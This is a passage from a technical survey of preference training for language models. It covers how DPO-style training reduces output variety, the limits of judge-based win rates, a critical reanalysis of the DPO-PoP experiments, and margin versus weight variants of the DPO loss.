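Suppose a model writes one of three equally good stories about a bear, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum of 0.160 gives new probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The third story goes from one answer in five to one in twenty.

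The first story's reward exceeds the third's by only 0.2 × log(0.5/0.2) = 0.18, so about 55% of annotators would choose the first. This slight bias raises the odds of the model telling the first story rather than the third from 2.5 to 15.6. The same change would happen with unlimited data and perfectly accurate probabilities, so it is not overfitting in the usual sense. Without the bias, the exponent would be 1 and the model would tell all three stories as often as before.

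A difference in true quality can still outweigh typicality. If the third story were better by 0.5, the exponential factor would multiply its odds by $e^5$, or about 148, more than enough to make it the most likely. Typicality matters most when responses are equally good, which is common in creative writing.

The measured $\alpha$ of 0.57 can't go straight into the formula, though, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, whereas the HelpSteer estimate uses the average per token. For a 200-token response, a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of about 0.003 on the total. With $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is then 1.03, a much milder sharpening than in the bear example. The derivation also assumes that the reference model is the base model used to measure typicality, although DPO normally starts from an SFT model. The direction of the effect is convincing, but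 the measured bias may be too small to explain a large loss of variety in long texts unless training also amplifies it.

### Measured losses of variety

Language models become less varied after preference training, at least in several open model families. *Verbalized Sampling* measures variety as one minus the average similarity between the embeddings of responses to the same prompt. It reports that the score fell from 22.5% for the base model to 5.3% after SFT and DPO in the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 family.

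Users can recover much of the lost variety by changing the prompt, apparently because preference training affects which story a model tells first more than the range of stories it can tell. Asking the Tülu model for several responses with their probabilities gave a diversity score of about 15% after DPO. Across a range of models, asking for one poem at a time scored 11.4%, asking for five scored 18.3%, and asking for five with probabilities scored 21.9%. A language model judge rated the quality about the same in all three cases. For jokes, the scores were 30.0%, 58.8% and 62.5%, so most of the gain came from asking for five jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that asking for probabilities worked about as well as asking for a list of all answers, or slightly worse.

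Claims about sameness also depend on what is being compared. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts, and reports that their metaphors about time fall into just two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed this example in four ways and found no such division. They also object that the original study compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which will differ more anyway. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the phenomenon is real. Their objection does not apply to the Tülu result, which compares the same family of models before and after training.

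### What win rates miss

A judge in a benchmark such as AlpacaEval 2 reads one response per prompt from the model it is testing. Let $w(y)$ be the probability that the judge prefers response $y$ to the comparison model's response. The model's expected win rate on the prompt is

$$W = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, w(y)$$

A model's expected win rate is a weighted average of its stories' win probabilities, so it can never exceed the highest of them. Suppose the three bear stories have win probabilities of 60%, 58% and 55%. A model that tells them equally often has an expected win rate of 57.7%, and one that always tells the first has 60%. Variety can't raise the win rate, and it lowers it whenever the judge likes one story even slightly more than the others. A developer who chooses training methods by win rate will therefore tend to favour methods that reduce variety.

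*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that full post-training made creative writing more preferred but less varied. The base model's stories had effectively 6.9 distinct types, as estimated by the Vendi Score. Two related models that had been fully trained, Think and Instruct, had about 2.6 each, yet both won more than 97% of comparisons with the base model. Their stories were probably better, because base models are poor at following instructions, but the win rate doesn't measure the 63% fall in variety. A third model, trained by reinforcement learning without a reward for creative writing, kept nearly all of the base model's variety and won only about half of its comparisons.

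Judges also can't see repetition across prompts. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) studies how often models reuse character names. A judge who reads one story can't know that its heroine shares her name with the heroines of a hundred others. Each story may deserve to win its comparison, even though someone who reads ten of them will be bored.

Length control does not solve this problem, because it corrects only for length. Judges are also less dependable when people's tastes differ. *Artificial Hivemind* found that scores from language model judges and reward models correlated less with human ratings on the responses that raters disagreed about most. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because an average of conflicting ratings is a noisier target.

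To detect a loss of variety, a benchmark has to collect several responses to the same prompt and compare them. It also needs a separate measure of quality, since a model that writes nonsense would also produce varied responses.

### Other explanations for the loss of variety

The penalty in RLHF and DPO can produce the same result without typicality bias, even when the labels are accurate. Suppose a model tells three stories equally often, and annotators prefer one of them to each of the others 55% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, that preference multiplies the story's odds by 7.4, so the optimal model tells it 79% of the time. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) cites work by Slocum and colleagues, who showed that preference learning with this penalty can amplify dominant preferences.

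Some of the loss of variety happens before preference training, so bias in preference pairs cannot explain it. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the Think and Instruct models both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but Think lost most of its variety at SFT and Instruct at DPO. DPO even slightly increased Think's variety on three mathematics and coding tasks.

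However, SFT does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models were more varied than the data they were supposed to match, and that fine-tuning could raise or lower variety to bring it closer to that of the data. The content of the SFT data may therefore matter more than the method. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* and *Verbalized Sampling* cite evidence that chat templates, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message, make responses more alike.

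These explanations are compatible, and studies so far have not separated the effect of weak pairs from the others. Running DPO on the same prompts with and without near-ties would help separate them, as would training that treats near-ties as ties. *Direct Diversity Optimization* describes DPO variants that treat them this way, so the loss no longer pushes the model to favor one of two similarly preferred responses. If typicality bias on close pairs is a major cause, these variants should preserve more variety than ordinary DPO.

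Another approach favours unusual responses directly. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes DivPO, which selects good but rare responses for training, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. In the bear example, DivPO might choose the third story over the first, which would counter the bias in pairs where quality does not determine which response is preferred.

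## When better classification of weak preferences comes with worse generation

Chittepu and colleagues trained two models with the same loss on UltraFeedback and found that the one better at ranking existing responses wrote worse answers. It ranked 80% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 71% for the other model, and had spent more of its training on weak preferences.

Their explanation is that this model overfitted to those preferences. The experiment is the most direct evidence that learning weak preferences well can make a model write worse, but several of its other results do not fit the explanation.

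### Labels that compare two preferences

The method, DPO-PoP, uses a new kind of label that Chittepu and colleagues call a preference over preferences, or PoP. An annotator reads two preference pairs, each with its own prompt, and decides which pair has the larger gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses. Given the hiking pair and the alcohol pair, the annotator should pick the alcohol pair.

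Annotators don't have to give a number for a PoP label. The paper cites studies of other annotation tasks in which people's comparisons were more reliable than their ratings. But annotators must read four responses for each label instead of two.

No human annotators took part in the study. In the main experiments, the researchers used UltraFeedback's ratings to label the pair with the larger rating gap as the stronger preference. They skipped comparisons where the two gaps differed by less than 1. They then discarded the ratings, so DPO-PoP's only information about preference strength was which pair was stronger.

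The label says that the reward gap of the stronger pair should exceed that of the weaker pair. DPO-PoP turns this into a target margin:

$$L_{\text{PoP}} = -\log \sigma(g_s - m), \qquad m = \min\big(10, \max(0, \hat g_w)\big)$$

Here $g_s$ is the implicit reward gap of the stronger pair, and $\hat g_w$ is the weaker pair's gap, as computed by a slowly updated copy of the model. Suppose the alcohol pair has a gap of 1.2 and the hiking pair a gap of 0.5. Plain DPO would give the alcohol pair a loss of 0.26 and a gradient factor of 0.23. DPO-PoP subtracts 0.5 from the alcohol pair's gap, which raises the loss to 0.40 and the gradient factor to 0.33. Training therefore keeps pushing the alcohol pair's gap further above the hiking pair's.

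Because the margin $m$ comes from the model, the model could lower the loss by shrinking the weaker pair's gap, or even by learning to prefer stretching to hiking. To prevent this, training treats $m$ as a constant, so a pair changes the model directly only when it is the stronger one in a comparison.

Margins can also drive each other up. If the hiking pair is the stronger member of another comparison, its gap grows, which raises the margin for the alcohol pair. Chittepu and colleagues found that without limits the loss fluctuated rapidly and could explode. They therefore capped the margin at 10 and computed it with the slow copy. At each step, the copy keeps 99% of its old parameters and takes 1% from the current model, so it needs about 70 steps to absorb half of a sudden change. The lower limit of zero applies when the model ranks the weaker pair wrongly, which would otherwise make the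 margin negative and the stronger pair's loss too small. A margin of zero gives the ordinary DPO loss.

### Iterative and random sampling

A dataset of 60,000 preference pairs allows about 1.8 billion comparisons, so the researchers had to choose which to use. They built two datasets, each with 120,000 comparisons, or two per preference pair.

Iterative sampling compares each preference pair with two weaker ones, so every pair is the stronger one equally often. Random sampling draws two preference pairs at random and labels the stronger one, which is seldom a weak pair. If no two pairs tie, the stronger one comes from the weakest quarter only when both draws do, which happens one time in 16.

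| Quarter of the dataset, by preference strength | Share of stronger members, iterative sampling | Share of stronger members, random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 25% | 6% |
| Second | 25% | 19% |
| Third | 25% | 31% |
| Strongest | 25% | 44% |

This varies the influence of weak preferences fairly cleanly. Under either scheme, the stronger pair's partner can be any weaker pair, so the typical target margin should be similar. The schemes differ in how often the model trains on each pair.

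Read strictly, the rule about rating gaps means that a pair with a gap below 1 could never be the stronger member, because its gap cannot exceed another pair's by a full point. By Pang and colleagues' counts, about 31% of UltraFeedback pairs fall below that threshold. The "weak" preferences that iterative sampling emphasizes would then be those with gaps somewhat above 1, and the near-ties would only supply margins. This conflicts with the statement that iterative sampling represents every pair equally, so the researchers may have relaxed the rule for the weakest pairs.

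### Results on Llama-3.2-3B

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback and then trained it with each method. They evaluated the writing mainly with UltraRM, a larger reward model trained on UltraFeedback, which they used to compare each model's answers with those of the plain DPO model. They also ran AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Accuracy on held-out pairs (%) | RewardBench (%) | Win rate over plain DPO (%) | Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
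|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.15 ± 0.18 | 75.46 ± 0.21 | – | 11.74 ± 0.74 |
| Target margin of 1 for every pair | 71.18 ± 0.28 | 75.78 ± 0.29 | 54.9 ± 0.34 | 11.74 ± 1.04 |
| Rating gap as target margin | 71.85 ± 0.34 | 77.45 ± 0.25 | 61.3 ± 1.15 | 12.40 ± 0.71 |
| Rating gap as pair weight | 72.05 ± 0.16 | 77.13 ± 0.29 | 53.7 ± 0.64 | 10.99 ± 0.79 |
| DPO-PoP, iterative sampling | 79.97 ± 0.41 | 76.73 ± 0.24 | 57.8 ± 0.88 | 12.30 ± 0.70 |
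| DPO-PoP, random sampling | 71.09 ± 0.21 | 78.87 ± 0.25 | 62.4 ± 1.12 | 14.24 ± 1.06 |

The paper describes its ± values as standard deviations over six runs in one place and as confidence intervals in another. Under either definition, random sampling led to better writing than iterative sampling, by about 5 points with UltraRM and 2 points on AlpacaEval 2. Random sampling also scored one point higher than the rating-gap margin with UltraRM, but that difference could be chance.

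The researchers also compared accuracy across rating gaps, and they attribute the high overall accuracy of iterative sampling to the model classifying weak preferences better and strong ones worse. The damage to strong preferences was probably limited, though. The rank correlation between the model's implicit reward gaps and the rating gaps was 0.37 under iterative sampling and 0.30 under plain DPO, so the model still tended to give stronger preferences larger gaps. The ordinary correlation, which depends on the size of the gaps as well as their order, was lower under iterative sampling (0.24) than under plain DPO (0.29), but a few extreme implicit gaps could account for that difference.

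Most of the accuracy advantage disappeared on RewardBench. Iterative sampling raised the Chat score from 75.7% under plain DPO to 87.7% and the Safety score from 71.5% to 81.3%. But Reasoning fell from 75.9% to 69.8%, and Chat-Hard, which includes trick questions and subtly different answers, fell from 64.5% to 59.6%. We would expect Chat-Hard to improve if the model had become better at judging close calls in general. Random sampling scored lower than iterative sampling on Chat, but higher on Reasoning and two points higher overall.

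UltraRM is also an imperfect measure of writing quality. It agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 69% of comparisons, where chance would give about 50%. In one of the paper's examples, which asked about street food vendors in Austin, the random-sampling model listed ten, including a pizzeria said to cut New York-style pizza into square portions, and scored 5.7. The iterative-sampling model listed eight, including the same taco chain twice, and scored 1.4. The first answer is fuller, but a reward model cannot check whether the vendors exist.

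### What overfitting would mean here

Accuracy on held-out pairs rose by nine points, whereas ordinary overfitting would have lowered it. Random errors in the labels cannot explain the rise, because the model could not predict them on new pairs. It must have learned a pattern in UltraFeedback's ratings.

That regularity could reflect real quality or a habit of the rater, such as a liking for longer or more familiar answers. The RewardBench results fit the second possibility, since learning a rater's habit would help the model on similar data and could hurt it elsewhere. The UltraRM result fits it less well, because UltraRM learned from the same ratings and should share many of the rater's habits, yet it also scored the random-sampling model's answers higher.

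Iterative sampling produced worse writing than random sampling, but not worse than plain DPO. It won 57.8% of comparisons with plain DPO, though its lead of 0.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 is small enough to be chance. Perhaps the target margins improve writing and the extra training on weak preferences then takes away part of the gain.

Held-out accuracy was also a poor guide to writing quality for the other methods in the table. Excluding iterative sampling, their accuracies were all between 71.1% and 72.1%, while their win rates over plain DPO ranged from 53.7% to 62.4%.

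The experiments with wrong PoP labels are harder to reconcile with the paper's explanation. Flipping a PoP label swaps the two pairs, so the model trains on the weaker one and uses the stronger one to set the margin. In one experiment, Chittepu and colleagues made a label correct with probability

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{difference in preference strength}}{\tau}\right)$$

If strength means the rating gap, a gap of 2 gives a correct label 88% of the time at $\tau = 1$ but only 53% at $\tau = 16$.

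| | Held-out accuracy, $\tau = 1$ | Held-out accuracy, $\tau = 16$ | Win rate over plain DPO, $\tau = 1$ | Win rate over plain DPO, $\tau = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative sampling | 80.6% | 84.3% | 56% | 56% |
| Random sampling | 67.2% | 69.5% | 56% | 59% |

When almost half the labels are wrong, the weakest quarter of preferences makes up about 25% of training under random sampling, up from 6% with clean labels. This is close to its share under iterative sampling with clean labels. Yet accuracy stayed near 70% and the win rate rose slightly. If the share of weak preferences explained the trade-off, accuracy should have climbed towards 80% and the win rate should have fallen.

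The comparison is rough because flipped labels also produce the wrong margins and the paper reports no spread for these runs. Still, it suggests that something besides the share of weak preferences separates the two schemes. The equal win rates at $\tau = 1$ suggest that even moderate labelling errors could erase the advantage of random sampling.

Chittepu and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of robustness and suggest that flipped labels regularize the model. But in their other noise experiment, they flipped every label with the same probability, and win rates declined under both schemes as that probability rose to 0.5. Labels at $\tau = 16$ are nearly as random as labels flipped with probability 0.5, so it is unclear why they did no harm.

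### Training budget, dataset size and model size

With two comparisons per preference pair, DPO-PoP trained for twice as many steps as the other methods. To check whether this explained the gains, the researchers trained the other methods for a second epoch. RewardBench scores and held-out accuracy fell in every case, with plain DPO dropping from 71.2% to 68.4% on held-out pairs. Win rates moved in both directions:

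| Method | Win rate after 1 epoch | Win rate after 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Target margin of 1 for every pair | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| Rating gap as target margin | 61.3% | 56.1% |
| Rating gap as pair weight | 53.7% | 59.5% |

None of these reached random sampling's 62.4%, so the extra steps probably do not explain all of its advantage. But iterative sampling, at 57.8%, now scores lower than the simple pair weight.

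Chittepu and colleagues describe random sampling as a version of the pair weight with a target margin added. Both methods give strong preferences more influence. If weak preferences were the main cause of poor writing, the pair weight alone should help noticeably. After one epoch, it won 53.7% of comparisons with plain DPO and scored 0.75 points lower on AlpacaEval 2, although that difference may be noise. Its results improved after a second epoch, so the poor first result looks more like undertraining than evidence against the idea. Chittepu and colleagues report no AlpacaEval 2 scores for the two-epoch runs, so the only evidence of that improvement comes from UltraRM.

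The trade-off did not appear when the researchers started from 7,500 preference pairs and varied the number of comparisons per pair.

| Comparisons per preference pair | Iterative: accuracy | Iterative: win rate | Random: accuracy | Random: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 55% | 67% | 57% |
| 2 | 67% | 68% | 66% | 71% |
| 4 | 65% | 77% | 66% | 77% |
| 8 | 64% | 75% | 65% | 77% |
| 16 | 63% | 69% | 66% | 72% |

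Both schemes peaked at 77%, and iterative sampling had no advantage in accuracy. The researchers suggest that win rates eventually fall because the model overfits to the inferred margins. That would be a different problem from overfitting to weak preferences, since it also occurred with random sampling.

The paper emphasizes DPO-PoP's 17-point lead over the rating-gap margin in this setting, 77% against 60%. Much of that lead probably comes from additional training. The rating-gap model trained on 7,500 examples, or about 120 steps, while DPO-PoP needed at least four times as many to reach 77%. With one comparison per pair, which made the amount of training equal, the rating-gap margin scored higher than both DPO-PoP schemes.

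Results on Llama-3.1-8B are broadly similar to those on the smaller model. Iterative sampling had a held-out accuracy of 82% and a win rate of 56% over plain DPO, compared with 71% and 63% for random sampling. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, random sampling scored 14.6%, iterative sampling 12.9% and plain DPO 10.4%. The rating-gap margin scored 11.2%, below iterative sampling, although UltraRM ranked it higher. The paper reports no spread for the 8B results, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret.

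In a last experiment, GPT-4.1-mini supplied the PoP labels for 5,000 preference pairs. The experiment used only random sampling, so it does not test the trade-off between the sampling schemes. The model trained with these labels won 62.2% of comparisons with plain DPO, while the one trained with the rating-gap margin won 56.9%. On AlpacaEval 2 they scored 11.1% and 10.4%, too close to show which is better.

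Among the conventional methods in this experiment, the most accurate one also did not produce the best writing, but for a different reason. The rating-gap weight gave the highest held-out accuracy, 64.0%, but its outputs won only 50.7% of comparisons with plain DPO. The rating-gap margin gave the lowest accuracy, 61.3%, and the best writing of the conventional methods. The weight reduces the influence of weak preferences, so too much emphasis on them cannot explain why it gave high accuracy without better writing.

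### The generalization bound

Chittepu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why random sampling should generalize better. They assume a linear reward function, which adds up a response's features with fixed weights, and prove an upper bound on how often it ranks a new pair wrongly:

$$\Pr(\text{wrong order}) \le \frac{\hat L}{\log 2} + \frac{2 \Lambda R\, S}{\sqrt{n}} + \sqrt{2 \log(2/\delta) / n}$$

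$\hat L$ is the average training loss with the margins included, and $n$ is the number of training examples. $S$ is the square root of the average of $1/m^2$, where $m$ is the margin of a training example. $\Lambda$ limits the size of the weights, and $R$ limits the size of the feature differences. The bound holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

The middle term grows sharply when some margins are small. If every margin is 2, it equals $\Lambda R/\sqrt{n}$. If a quarter of the examples instead have a margin of 0.2, it becomes 5.1 times as large, and if 6% do, 2.7 times as large. Random sampling includes fewer weak preferences, and the paper argues that this makes the middle term smaller and the bound tighter.

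The argument has problems even as an account of classification. DPO-PoP allows margins of exactly zero, and a single zero makes $S$ infinite, so the bound gives no information about the method as implemented. The argument also compares only the middle terms, although larger margins tend to increase the training loss in the first term. Finally, a tighter upper bound does not guarantee a lower error rate.

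The bound also applies only to new pairs from the same distribution as the training examples. UltraFeedback's held-out pairs come closest to meeting that condition, and iterative sampling was nine points more accurate on them, the opposite of what the argument would suggest. Chittepu and colleagues say the effect should appear more strongly when test data differ from the training data, as on RewardBench and AlpacaEval 2. This is a reasonable conjecture, but the theorem does not cover such a shift. They also say the bound provides intuition for large neural networks but no direct guarantee.

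We can't use a bound of this kind to determine what happens to generated text, because it concerns only how a model ranks two given responses. The two hypothetical models in the earlier displacement example would classify the hiking and stretching pair identically, although one of them mostly wrote responses other than those two. The quality of those other responses affects the win rate but not whether the model classifies the pair correctly.

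### Other evidence on ranking and win rate

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) studies the connection between classification and generation without separating weak preferences from strong ones. It measures ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This is stricter in one respect than accuracy based on DPO's implicit reward, which depends only on how the probabilities have changed relative to the reference model.

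For example, suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen response from −120 to −115 and lowers that of the rejected response from −100 to −107. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit reward gap is 1.2, so RewardBench, which scores DPO models by implicit reward, would count the pair as correct. But the model is still about 3,000 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one.

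Chen and colleagues found that such cases are common. On a validation set from AlpacaFarm, four well-known chat models gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one in only 40–42% of pairs. Correcting for response length raised this to 53–54%. They also found that DPO rarely corrects the reference model's wrong rankings. All four were usable chatbots, so a model can evidently write well even if it ranks the responses in a preference dataset poorly.

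Chen and colleagues show that even a perfectly trained model would rank some weak pairs wrongly. With $\beta = 0.1$, a 55% preference justifies only the 7.4-fold change in odds calculated earlier. If the reference model considers the rejected response 100 times as likely as the chosen one, the ideal model should still consider it about 13 times as likely. To rank this pair correctly, a model would have to change the odds much more than the preference justifies. An 88% preference multiplies the odds by about 450 million, enough to reverse a far larger initial error. Pushing ranking accuracy towards 100% would therefore require larger changes than the preferences justify, mostly on weak pairs.

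The same study found that ranking accuracy and win rate rise together while the model is close to the reference model, but become negatively correlated once it has moved too far. A possible reason is that the model then writes text unlike either response in the dataset, so its ranking of those responses is a weaker guide to its own writing. The models trained with iterative and random sampling may also have moved different distances from the reference model. Comparing them at equal distances would help show whether weak preferences caused the difference in their writing.

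*Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that the problem also affects the DPO loss. In simulations with known preference probabilities, it plots the loss of many possible models against their win rates, and in some pairs the model with the lower loss also has the lower win rate. The loss measures how well a model's implied probabilities match annotators' choices, whereas the win rate measures how often annotators would choose what the model writes. A model can therefore lower its loss without raising its win rate, even when the preferences contain no errors.

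However, ranking can improve without making the writing worse. In *AMaPO*, Deng, Feng and Lei (2026) propose a target margin that adapts to each pair, strengthening the gradient when the model ranks the pair wrongly and weakening it when the ranking is right. They report improvements in both ranking accuracy and downstream alignment. Models probably misrank weak preferences more often than strong ones, so this method may well give weak preferences more influence, as iterative sampling does.

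## Giving strong preferences more influence through margins and weights

Suppose annotators rate preferences as 1 (slightly better), 2 (better) or 3 (much better), and the alcohol pair gets a 3. There are two simple ways to add that number, $m$, to the DPO loss. It can go inside the logistic function as a target margin, or in front of the logarithm as a pair weight. With $g$ as the implicit reward gap,

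$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(g - m), \qquad L_{\text{weight}} = -m \log \sigma(g)$$

The gradient factor, which determines how strongly the pair affects the model's update, is $\sigma(m - g)$ with the margin and $m\,\sigma(-g)$ with the weight. The table gives both for $m = 3$.

| Implicit reward gap | Plain DPO | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
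| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

The weight triples the push at every gap, so it has the largest effect on pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Once the model has learned a pair, the push fades as quickly as in plain DPO. A margin cannot raise the factor above 1, but it delays the decline by three units of gap. At a gap of 4, the push with the margin is still five times as large as with the weight.

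Weights and margins also differ in how much they favour a strong pair over a weak one. If the hiking pair has $m = 1$, weights give the alcohol pair three times the hiking pair's push whenever the two have the same gap. Margins give it only 1.3 times the push at the start of training (0.95 against 0.73), but seven times once both pairs have a gap of 6. In a short training run that never reaches such gaps, margins will barely favour strong preferences. The hiking pair's own margin also raises its starting push from 0.50 to 0.73, so this scheme does not reduce the influence of weak pairs in absolute terms.

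### The effect on a pair's best gap

If many annotators label the same pair and a share $p$ prefers response A, plain DPO has its lowest average loss at a gap of $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. A weight multiplies the whole average by a constant, so the best gap stays the same. A margin that always favours A replaces $g$ with $g - m$, which moves the best gap to

$$g^* = m + \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For an 88% preference, a margin of 3 raises the best gap from 2 to 5. Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 5 would mean a 99.3% preference, so the margin deliberately makes the model overstate the strength of the preference.

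In a real dataset, an annotator who prefers B adds a pair with B as the chosen response and a margin in B's favour, so opposing margins partly cancel. With a margin of 3 on every label, the best gap for a 95% preference rises from 2.9 to 5.9, an increase close to the full margin. For a 55% preference it rises from 0.2 to 1.6, and for an even split it stays at 0.

With only one label per pair, the margin loss and the weighted loss both keep falling as the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses grows. Margins and weights therefore don't stop a model from memorizing a weak preference, whereas a soft label would.

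Weights still matter because pairs share parameters. If a model can respond only to length, for example, one gap between longer and shorter responses has to fit every pair. Suppose 60 of 100 labels on weak pairs favour the longer response, while 22 of 30 labels on strong pairs favour the shorter one. Without weights, the totals are 68 to 62 for longer responses, and the best gap is 0.09 in their favour. With a weight of 3 on the strong pairs, the totals become 106 to 84 for shorter responses, and the best gap is 0.23 in their favour. The weight leaves each pair's own optimum unchanged but gives the strong pairs enough influence to reverse the shared gap.

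### DPO with an offset

Meta's researchers introduced the margin loss in *Llama 2* to train reward models on graded preferences. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, apply the same idea to DPO. Their method, ODPO, sets the margin from the scores of the two responses:

$$m = \alpha\, f\big(\text{score}(y_w) - \text{score}(y_l)\big)$$

Here $f$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ controls the size of the margin. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $f$ leaves its input unchanged, the hiking pair, scored 0.9 and 0.8, gets a margin of 0.1, and the alcohol pair, scored 0.8 and 0.1, gets a margin of 0.7.

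Amini and colleagues justify the loss by adding random noise to each response's reward. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the chosen response's noisy reward is higher than the rejected one's with probability $\sigma(g)$, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that it is higher by more than $m$ is $\sigma(g - m)$, and ODPO trains the model to maximize this probability.

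This probability is not the chance that an annotator will say "much better". As Khorasani and colleagues note about losses of this kind, the two events "A wins by more than $m$" and "B wins by more than $m$" leave out the outcomes in between. With a gap of 0 and a margin of 3, each event has a probability of 4.7%, so the probability that neither occurs is 90.5%. ODPO is a reasonable way to require larger gaps, but it does not model how annotators choose a grade.

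Amini and colleagues first tested ODPO on the film-review task from the robust DPO experiments, using scores from a sentiment classifier. They compared trained models by average reward and by distance from the model before preference training, and looked for models that no other model beat on both measures. ODPO produced all of these unbeaten models when training used 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, and 66% of them when it used 7,500. In a similar experiment on avoiding toxic text, ODPO produced all of the unbeaten models with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs and 57% with 10,000.

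These shares do not show how large ODPO's advantage was. ODPO also had more information about the test than DPO did, because the classifier that scored the results had also set ODPO's margins, while DPO received only the order of each pair. Using that information is fair when exact scores are easy to get, but advice and stories have no such scores. The summarization experiment is closer to those tasks because it used human ratings to set the margins. ODPO's summaries beat human-written ones more often than DPO's did, on average across sampling temperatures.

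### Scaled Bradley–Terry

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues compared the margin and the weight directly. They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 6,766 pairs, with $m$ set to the annotators' rating of preference strength (1, 2 or 3). They call the weighted loss Scaled Bradley–Terry.

| Loss | RewardBench overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
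| Plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Weight | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

The weight scored 1.2 points higher overall, mostly because of Chat-Hard, where the better response is less obvious. It also scored highest when training started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. That model scored 93.0 before any preference training, and ended at 92.7 with the plain loss, 93.0 with the margin and 93.7 with the weight.

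A lead of about one point is modest evidence. For each of the three losses, Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates and several saved checkpoints, then reported the one with the highest RewardBench score. They therefore used the same benchmark to select the models and to compare them. The comparison is fair because they treated all three losses this way, but chance could explain more of the lead than if they had selected the models on separate data. They report no repeated runs.

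Their explanation for the result is only partly convincing. When the model correctly gives a "much better" pair a gap of 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is 0.94. They suggest that such a high loss on a correct ranking could push the model away from it. But the gradient of the margin loss always widens the gap, and here the two losses have gradients of almost equal size, 0.88 and 0.81. Any damage would have to come indirectly, through other pairs. A more likely explanation is that the weighted loss corrects serious mistakes faster. At a gap of −3, its gradient is nearly three times as large as that of the margin loss.

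Wang and colleagues also argue that the weight makes training more robust to annotation errors, since most errors occur on slight preferences, which get the smallest weight. This is plausible but hard to test with their data, because they had already removed the pairs on which annotators disagreed about which response was better. The slight preferences that remained were therefore unusually clean.

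The advantage almost disappeared when they used the same three losses to train a language model with DPO:

| Method | MT-Bench | Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct before training | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| Plain DPO | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| DPO with margin | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| DPO with weight | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |

The standard error on AlpacaEval 2 is about 1.7 points, and the Arena-Hard confidence intervals extend nearly 3 points either way, so these two benchmarks cannot distinguish between the three losses. The weighted loss has a small lead on MT-Bench, which the team used to choose checkpoints. All three models scored lower on Arena-Hard than the model they started from.

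The DPO experiment may hardly have tested the margin. A margin is measured in units of implicit reward, so the change in log-probabilities it requires depends on $\beta$. The best margin run used $\beta = 0.001$, so a gap of 3 required the chosen response's log-probability to gain 3,000 on the rejected one's, or nearly 4 per token for two responses of 400 tokens each. Training almost certainly never produced a gain near that size, so the gradient factors for the three grades would have stayed near their starting values of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, and the margin would have worked like a mild weight.

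The choice of labels affected the score more than the choice of loss. Plain DPO scored 40.4% on AlpacaEval 2 when Wang and colleagues built pairs from the stated preferences, but 32.6% when they used the older helpfulness ratings of individual responses. That 7.8-point difference is about ten times the largest difference between the three losses.

Weighting might be more useful in the reward model than in DPO. The strongest language model in the study scored 85.0% on Arena-Hard after reinforcement learning with a weighted reward model. But Wang and colleagues did not repeat that training with the plain or margin reward model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the weight. In Chittepu and colleagues' DPO experiments, a rating-gap margin produced better writing than a rating-gap weight after one epoch but worse writing after two.

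### Margins from the model's own gaps

Many datasets don't record how strong each preference is. Sun and colleagues propose γ-PO, which instead estimates strength from the current gap between the two responses under the model being trained. It sets larger target margins for pairs with larger gaps.

For a batch of $n$ pairs with gaps $g_i$, the method chooses margins $\gamma_i$ that minimize

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log \sigma(g_i - \gamma_i) + \tau \sum_i p_i \log(n p_i), \qquad \gamma_i = n\, p_i\, \gamma_0$$

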